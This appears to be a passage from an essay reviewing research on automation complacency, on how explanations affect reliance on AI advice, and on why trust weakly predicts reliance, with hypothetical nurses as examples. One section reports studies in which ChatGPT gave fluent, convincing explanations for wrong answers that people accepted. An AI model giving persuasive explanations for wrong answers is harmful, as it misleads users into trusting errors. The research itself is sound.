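The interaction is difficult to interpret because people rated the AI's usefulness after using it, so their choices may have affected their ratings. Someone who noticed that an accident was on an unrelated road would reject the recommendation and probably think less of the AI, while someone who missed this would follow it and might rate the AI as useful. Expectancy and behaviour would then be related even if expectancy had no effect on behaviour. It is less obvious why this should happen only with explanations, but an experimenter could rule it out by asking about expectancy before the task.

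The researchers also measured complacency potential after the task, although it precedes behaviour in the framework they were testing. Using one version of a program rather than another for about 15 minutes was enough to change people's scores. This casts doubt on the view that the scale measures a lasting trait, especially as its questions were about AI in general.

The experiment also did not record what people looked at. Someone who ignored the map and someone who studied it but misjudged the accident's location would both have followed the wrong recommendation. The experiment therefore measured commission errors, which may or may not have resulted from complacent behaviour.

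The explanations were unlikely to expose an error because they named the kind of disruption, and only its location mattered. The text was also separate from the map, so reading it may have drawn attention away from the one place where the error was visible. The researchers mention this possibility but call it speculative because they did not measure attention.

This may explain why giving reasons helped in the first convoy experiment but did harm here. When RoboLeader cited a bomb, participants knew which of the commander's messages to look for, and it might say the bomb had been cleared. An explanation that mentioned snowfall on a map gave people nothing similar to check. On this reading, the effect of an explanation depends less on its length than on whether it directs people to evidence that could contradict it. Neither experiment tested this directly, and the tasks also differed in other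 ways.

Some of the printed statistics are also wrong. For the overall effect of explanations on following advice, the paper gives an *F* value of 0.50 and a *p* value of 0.002, but with 90 people that *F* value corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.48. The test of willingness to hand over work contains a similar mismatch. However, the researchers repeated both comparisons with other methods. A Welch test, which allows the groups to differ in variance, confirmed the difference in willingness to hand over work (*p* = 0.028). A Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, confirmed that people with explanations followed more wrong recommendations (*p* < 0.001).

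The evidence for the interaction is weaker. The researchers checked it by resampling their data, but each person's behaviour score could take only five values, from none to all of the four wrong recommendations. The study needs repeating with more people and more wrong recommendations before anyone relies on this result.

### Answers from language models

Language models such as ChatGPT usually explain their answers without being asked, and their explanations can be fluent even when the answers are wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports two studies of how such explanations affect people.

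In the first study, in June 2024, 16 people answered factual and reasoning questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 cases, and people agreed with 33 of those answers. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people agreed with nine of those answers. Their average confidence was 6.15 out of 7 when they agreed with a wrong answer and 5.97 when they agreed with a right one, so their confidence did not help identify the errors. One participant, who knew a lot about language models, said of an explanation, "I would put this on my homework and submit it".

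The same participant rejected an answer in another task after noticing that ChatGPT was inconsistent. Sources also helped, as people across the study gave a correct answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked its sources. But in four of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer. The study had only 16 participants, so these figures don't establish how common such outcomes are.

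In the second study, a controlled experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an AI called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so participants could seldom rely on what they already knew.

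Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on its wrong answers when it provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both predictions about explanations therefore had some support, since an explanation generally made an answer more convincing but a visible flaw in it could expose an error.

This result matches the route-choice experiment for wrong advice but not for correct advice, which people in that experiment followed slightly less often when they saw explanations. Theta's explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree in general. The route explanations mainly made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Theta's explanations also gave people information relevant to the question, whereas the route explanations gave them little that helped in choosing a route.

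The experiment with Theta does not settle whether expectancy and explanations interact. Its main analysis modelled the chance that person *i* would agree with Theta on question *j* as

log(*p*_ij / (1 − *p*_ij)) = *S*_ij + *u*_i + *v*_j,

where *S*_ij combines the effects of correctness, explanations and sources, *u*_i is that person's general readiness to agree, and *v*_j is the effect of the question. Two people can have different values of *u*, but the model assumes that an explanation changes the log-odds of agreement by the same amount for both. To test the interaction, researchers would have to measure expectancy before the first question and let the effect of explanations vary with it. They could also record whether people opened the sources, as this experiment did, which would provide the measure of checking that the route-choice experiment lacked.

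Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that "cognitive forcing functions", system features that push users to think analytically, reduced overreliance on AI advice more than explanations did. However, users tended to trust and prefer systems that demanded less thought, even when they performed worse with them. A hospital that chose its dosing aid by asking nurses which version they trusted most might therefore choose the one that led to more errors.

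*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice made people less likely to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers suggest that the stakes help determine whether AI advice replaces a person's judgement or only informs it. The AI in the experiment was almost always wrong, so the effect might differ with an AI that is usually right.

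They offer three possible explanations, which they did not test against one another. People may trust the AI, they may see less downside in committing to an answer that is already available, or fluent text may suppress the uncertainty that would otherwise make them pause. Only the first explanation requires trust. If it is correct, people who expect more of an AI should be more likely to accept its wrong answers. If fluency is responsible, a well-written explanation could mislead Ines as easily as Ruth, however little Ines expected of the dosing aid.

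## Why trust and predisposition predict reliance weakly

Trust can explain why people accept a machine's wrong answers only if trust and reliance are related. Researchers often assume they are closely related, and some measure trust by how often people use a system or follow its advice. This would make sense only if trust and reliance nearly always went together.

### How weak the relationship is

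Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 correlations from experiments that measured both trust and reliance. Participants reported their trust in questionnaires, and reliance meant switching automation on or agreeing with it. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust and reliance shared about 2 per cent of their variance. If we picked two participants at random, the more trusting one would rely more on the automation about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if trust and reliance were unrelated.

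The exact average correlation is uncertain. Patton's discussion gives it as 0.13, but weighting the listed correlations by number of participants gives 0.16. Eleven of the 25 correlations come from two papers. Another paper reported the size of its significant correlation but not of its non-significant one, which probably raises the average slightly. The relationship would still be weak after correcting for these problems.

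The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest comes from one of two experiments by Muir and Moray, each with six people, and the other produced −0.16. With six people, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, likewise found a low average correlation across people. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. This difference alone doesn't make the correlation weak, since the correlation would be perfect if everyone's reliance rose by exactly half as much as their trust. But a hospital that judged an improved dosing aid by nurses' trust ratings would overestimate how much more they would use it.

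Trust may be more closely related to monitoring than to reliance, though the evidence is thin. Across two studies with only 41 people in total, Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and looking at the automation, meaning that more trusting people tended to look less. In one study, which tested 35 people in a driving task, general predisposition to trust and trust in the situation had almost the same correlation with monitoring (−0.25 and −0.27), but neither would be significant in a sample that small.

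The average also leaves out an experiment by Pak and colleagues, in which people could ask for more information before accepting an aid's advice. Those who trusted the aid more tended to ask more often (*r* = 0.35), and including the experiment weakens the average to −0.14. Patton left it out because asking for information and making sense of it takes more effort than a glance. That is reasonable, but checking can take that kind of effort in practice too, as when a nurse opens a patient's chart.

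The kind of trust also matters. In *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, NASA researchers Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked less often at an automated task when they trusted the system's performance more. Trust in how the system worked or in its purpose showed no such relationship.

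### Seventeen army aviators

A US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, November 2025), measured predisposition, trust and reliance in the same 17 aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four five-minute sessions, the aviators monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources, all at once. They could hand any of these tasks to automation whenever they liked, and the program also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped.

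Beforehand, the aviators answered six questions about their general propensity to trust automation. After each session, they rated their trust in this system. Those with a higher propensity reported more trust (*p* = 0.047), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49. But neither propensity nor trust significantly predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted prompts. They also used automation that was 70 per cent reliable about as much as automation that was 90 per cent reliable.

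Whether the aviators handed over a task depended more clearly on which task it was. Each aviator had four sessions, so there were 68 opportunities to hand over each task. They handed over resource management without a prompt in 59 of these and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload as high.

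The study found no relationship between trust and use, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a simple correlation among 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.15, as in Patton's review, a study of this size would detect it about 9 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would take about 350 people. The effect of the task was easier to detect because every aviator did all four tasks, which allowed comparisons within the same person. The study therefore gives good reason to think that the task matters, but little indication of how much less trust matters.

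### Other causes of reliance

The relationship may be weak because reliance has many other causes. Patton lists several that Hoff and Bashir identified, including the effort of switching a system on, the available alternatives, time pressure and the operator's physical state. Each can change what people do without changing how much they trust the system. Ines distrusts the dosing aid but follows it when she can't spare four minutes, so a correlation would count her as low in trust and high in reliance.

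Two experiments in Patton's review show that people can monitor automation less without trusting it more. Zhang and Yang found that when people had more to do, they looked less at an automated task, although their trust in it didn't change. Karpinsky and colleagues found that people with more to do looked less at the automated task and also trusted it less. These results suggest that trust isn't the only reason people neglect automation.

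The difficulty of the automated task can also increase reliance while reducing trust. As *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains, people may rely more on an aid when a task seems difficult, even if they could do better alone. But the aid is likely to make more mistakes on a difficult task, and noticing them may reduce trust.

Self-confidence is the other cause that researchers have studied most. John Lee and Neville Moray argued in 1994 that people compare their trust in automation, *T*, with their confidence in doing the job by hand, *S*, and use the automation more when

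*D* = *T* − *S*

is larger. Suppose Ruth rates her trust in the dosing aid at 7 out of 10 and her own arithmetic at 9, while Ines rates the aid at 4 and her arithmetic at 2. *D* is −2 for Ruth and 2 for Ines, so Ines should rely on the aid more, although she trusts it less.

Patton tested this idea with about 150 students, who dispatched trucks from a simulated warehouse while matching package codes. An alert that was right 13 times in 15 could tell them when a truck was full, and they chose twice whether to use it. Students who never used it trusted it less than the others, but those who used it twice didn't trust it more than those who used it once. All three groups differed in self-confidence and in the gap between trust and self-confidence. Self-confidence was lowest among the students who used the alert twice.

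However, the students gave their ratings after choosing. Working by hand for a session may have made some of them more confident, in which case their confidence was a result of the choice rather than its cause.

In Patton's second experiment, 50 people tried to identify a hostile ship among several others, with an aid they could switch on. Use of the aid correlated at 0.25 with trust and at 0.27, only slightly higher, with the difference between trust and self-confidence. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

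An earlier and larger experiment counts against the self-confidence account more directly. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, had 253 students search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and let them use an automatic screener. Trust in the screener and liking for it both had significant effects on use. Students' confidence in their own ability did not, and it did not change the effect of trust.

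If reliance depended on *D*, then for some constants *a* and *b* it would equal

*a* + *b*(*T* − *S*) = *a* + *bT* − *bS*,

so self-confidence should matter exactly as much as trust, in the opposite direction. Drzakowski's results don't fit that. One possible reason is that luggage screening was new to the students, who may have had little idea how good they were at it.

Even where self-confidence affects reliance, it doesn't ensure that people use automation when they need it. In the warehouse task, students matched 93 per cent of packages in the easy version and 81 per cent in the difficult one, but were about equally confident in both. In the ship experiment, people's accuracy without the aid was almost uncorrelated with how often they switched it on (0.007). Yet people who switched it on were right 47 per cent of the time, and those who left it off 19 per cent.

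### Experience replacing predisposition

Predisposition might also predict reliance weakly because, as Lee and See expected, it matters less as people gain experience. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2008 study by Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen in support. *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) describes trust in a new technology as vague and quick to change at first, and more stable once people know the system.

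A related experiment suggests that attitudes to a particular system can lose their influence in the same way. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues showed people X-ray images and gave them conflicting advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Among participants who relied on advice, those who liked the automation better than the person relied on it more and more during the first half of the task. In the later part, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to reliance.

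That last result is a problem for this explanation. If experience replaces predisposition, trust based on experience should predict reliance better as experience grows, but in this experiment it didn't. The aviators' results are also a problem. After only 20 minutes with the automation, their predisposition was still related to their stated trust, so experience had not replaced it, but there was no sign of it in their behavior.

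### The product of two weak links

Even if experience didn't weaken it, the effect of predisposition on reliance would be small if it worked only through trust. Suppose a difference of one standard deviation in predisposition changes trust by 0.4 standard deviations, and a difference of one standard deviation in trust changes reliance by 0.3. The indirect effect of predisposition on reliance is then

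0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

That is under 1.5 per cent of the variance in reliance. A researcher would need about 540 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

Both of those assumed links are stronger than the averages from the reviews. Multiplying Yu's correlation of 0.25 between propensity and trust in AI by Patton's 0.15 between trust and reliance gives about 0.04, which would take more than 5,000 people to detect. If predisposition affects later trust only through initial trust, as Miller and colleagues hypothesized, that adds another link and makes the effect smaller still. Experiments with a few dozen participants therefore can't distinguish a small effect of predisposition on reliance from no effect.

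The calculation assumes that predisposition affects behaviour only through trust. But predisposition might also, for example, make a person more likely to try a system. The same question arises in research on trust between people. The meta-analysis *Trust, trustworthiness, and trust propensity* (2007) describes it as unclear whether trust accounts for the whole effect of propensity on behaviour.

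### General attitudes and particular acts

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, whose sequence from belief to behaviour Lee and See borrowed, also argued that an attitude predicts behaviour best when the two are equally specific. Whether Ruth says she trusts machines is a poor predictor of whether she will check one heparin dose at three in the morning, but it should better predict how often she checks all the machines she uses over a year.

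The complacency questionnaires fit this pattern. Merritt and colleagues' questionnaire items about monitoring predicted people's intention to monitor better than the 1993 scale did. The NASA meta-analysis also fits, since the decision to look away from a system has more to do with how well the system performs than with what it is for.

This kind of mismatch better explains why predisposition predicts reliance weakly than why trust does. The aviators rated the system they had used a few minutes earlier, and their ratings still didn't predict how they used it. But those ratings may also have been too general, because an aviator who trusted the automation with resource management but not with communications had to give one set of answers for both.

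### Errors of measurement

Questionnaires and behaviour logs both contain random error, which makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Psychologists can correct for this if they know how consistent each measure is. They call this consistency "reliability", which here has nothing to do with how often a machine is right. If *c*_x and *c*_y are the consistencies of the two measures, from 0 to 1, the corrected correlation is

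*r*_true = *r*_observed / √(*c*_x *c*_y).

Measurement error can't explain why the 1993 complacency scale fails to predict intended monitoring. If the complacency scales and the questions about intended monitoring all have a consistency of 0.79, correcting for measurement error changes the correlation for the monitoring scale from −0.38 to about −0.48, but the correlation for the 1993 scale only from −0.08 to about −0.10. For the corrected correlation of the 1993 scale to reach −0.38, both the scale and the questions about intended monitoring would need a consistency of about 0.21, which would make them almost useless.

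It could explain more of the gap between trust and behaviour, because experimenters often observe only a few decisions. Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.30, the trust questionnaire has a consistency of 0.90, and a single decision has a consistency of only 0.10 because so much else affects it. Averaging over more decisions makes the behaviour measure more consistent, and the observed correlation rises:

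| Decisions observed per person | Consistency of the behaviour measure | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

An experiment with four wrong recommendations, like the one on route choice, would find about half the true correlation. Even after correcting for this, the correlation would be modest, since a correlation of 0.30 leaves 91 per cent of the variance in reliance unexplained.

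A trust questionnaire can also give consistent results while measuring something other than trust. Kohn and colleagues warn that new researchers tend to write their own untested trust questionnaires, and that some popular questionnaires may be flawed. They note that only one of the six main components in Mayer and colleagues' model is trust itself. A questionnaire meant to measure trust may instead measure how capable people think the system is.

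Measures of reliance have a similar problem when they count how often people agree with an aid. Suppose two people make yes-or-no decisions and ignore the aid. One is right 80 per cent of the time, the other 60 per cent, and the aid 90 per cent. If their errors are unrelated to the aid's, the better one will agree with it in 74 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and the worse one in 58 per cent. By this measure, the better one relied on the aid more, although neither relied on it at all. Differences in skill can therefore look like differences in reliance and obscure the effect of trust.

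### Conditions in which trust matters more

An average correlation of 0.15 could reflect a correlation of 0.45 in a third of situations and zero in the rest. Hoff and Bashir proposed that trust is less strongly related to reliance when people can't judge how much the automation is helping them or have little freedom to choose. Similarly, Chancey and Handley argue in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that reliability affects dependence through trust only if the person faces an obvious choice and depending on the system involves some risk.

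Ines's trust should have little effect on what she does on an understaffed night, when she has little freedom to choose. It should matter more on a quiet night, when she could calculate every rate herself. Similarly, in Mayer and colleagues' model, differences in trust matter only at some levels of risk.

The correlations in Patton's review vary, partly by chance because the samples are small. By a rough calculation, chance accounts for between a third and three fifths of the variance among them. The rest could reflect different conditions, or merely different questionnaires and measures of reliance.

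The aviators clearly had a choice but ran no real risk, so Chancey and Handley could argue that trust would not be expected to affect the aviators' reliance. But Drzakowski's students ran no real risk either, and their trust did affect their use of the screener. It is easy to identify a missing condition after a study finds no relationship, so to test this explanation, researchers need to vary the freedom to choose or the level of risk within one experiment and predict in advance where the correlation will be higher.

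### Differences between people and changes within a person

Nearly all the correlations so far compare different people, so they don't show whether a person relies on a system more when that person's own trust rises. Some invented figures for Ruth and Ines show how different the results can be when we compare people and when we follow one person over time. Suppose Ines always has sicker patients than Ruth, and so less time to check.

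| Night | Ruth's trust (out of 10) | Doses Ruth accepts unchecked | Ines's trust (out of 10) | Doses Ines accepts unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 40% | 3 | 60% |
| Second | 8 | 50% | 4 | 70% |
| Third | 9 | 60% | 5 | 80% |

Two nurses, Ruth and Ines, each accept more doses unchecked on nights when they trust the aid more. But every night, Ines accepts more unchecked doses than Ruth, although she trusts the aid less. A researcher who compared the nurses with each other would conclude that trust reduces reliance, while one who followed either nurse over several nights would conclude that trust increases it.

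Lee and Moray's work suggests that something like this happens in practice. Patton's review includes three correlations across 18 operators of their simulated pasteurisation plant, all slightly negative (from −0.17 to −0.23). But Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, followed operators of the plant over time. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias explained most of the variation in their reliance. In a later experiment in the same series, operators also checked automation more often when they didn't trust it.

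Trust explains only part of the model's success. Self-confidence and individual biases contributed too. Models of this type also use earlier values to predict later ones, so part of the fit may come from operators continuing what they were already doing.

Lee found that the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, which is some of the best evidence that predisposition affects reliance. Predisposition might set a person's usual level of use, while trust and self-confidence move use above or below that level.

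Patton's third experiment changed how difficult the ship task seemed without changing its actual difficulty. People's use of the aid was related to their perceived workload and to changes in the difference between their trust and their self-confidence.

A hospital might therefore learn more by asking the same nurse about her trust every month than by comparing nurses once, because a rise in her trust could be a sign that she has begun to check less.

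### The case that trust still matters

Several findings suggest that trust affects reliance more than a correlation of 0.15 implies. When experimenters make automation more reliable, both trust and reliance generally rise. Patton cites three studies in which trust statistically accounted for at least part of the effect of reliability on reliance. Drzakowski found effects of trust in a larger sample than most, and Lee found that trust helped predict changes in use over time.

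Trust may also affect reliance less in laboratory tasks than in real work. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand the automation completely. Participants in an experiment usually have a short training session and a few gauges to watch, and can often work out what the automation is doing. A nurse can't see how a dosing aid has weighed a patient's blood results, so whether she follows its advice depends more on her trust in it.

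A weak correlation can matter in a large organisation. Suppose a health service divided 10,000 nurses into halves by trust, and again by reliance. If the correlation were 0.15, about 2,740 of the 5,000 more trusting nurses would be in the more reliant half, compared with 2,260 of the 5,000 less trusting nurses. The service couldn't predict what any one nurse would do, but it would have reason to care about a change in average trust.

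Trust can also affect people without changing how much they rely on a system. Patton suggests that operators who must depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and watch it more closely, at the expense of their other tasks.

On the other hand, some of the correlation may exist because reliance increases trust. Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989 that people want to trust the things they depend on. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* reports two experiments in which people who had learned to depend more on AI trusted its health information more, and their trust differed less between accurate and inaccurate information. If dependence produces trust, even 0.15 could overstate how much trust influences reliance.

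### What would separate the explanations

The five explanations can all be partly true, but each makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Reliance has other causes | Trust predicts reliance better among people with equal workload and self-confidence |
| Experience replaces predisposition | Predisposition predicts reliance on the first day but not after a month, while trust predicts it at least as well as before |
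| General attitudes don't match particular acts | A general questionnaire predicts checking across many machines better than checking of any one machine |
| Measures contain error | Longer questionnaires and more observations of the same machine strengthen the correlations |
| Trust matters only in some conditions | With the same people and the same measures, the correlation appears when they have a free choice and something at stake, and disappears otherwise |

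Two of these explanations, error in the measures and an attitude that is too general, are easy to confuse because in both cases observing more behaviour should improve prediction. They differ in which behaviour the researcher needs to add. Logging another hundred of Ruth's heparin doses would reduce random error, but a question about machines in general would still match her heparin doses poorly. Logging how she uses the ward's pumps, monitors and alarms would give a broader measure of behaviour that matches the question better.

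A hospital could test most of the predictions in one trial. It could measure nurses' predisposition before the dosing aid arrived, ask them about their trust and self-confidence every week, and log their checks on several machines for some months. It could also assign extra staff to randomly chosen nights, so that nurses had time to check on some nights but not others. If trust predicted checking only on the well-staffed nights, hiring another nurse would improve checking more than trying to change how much the nurses trust the aid.
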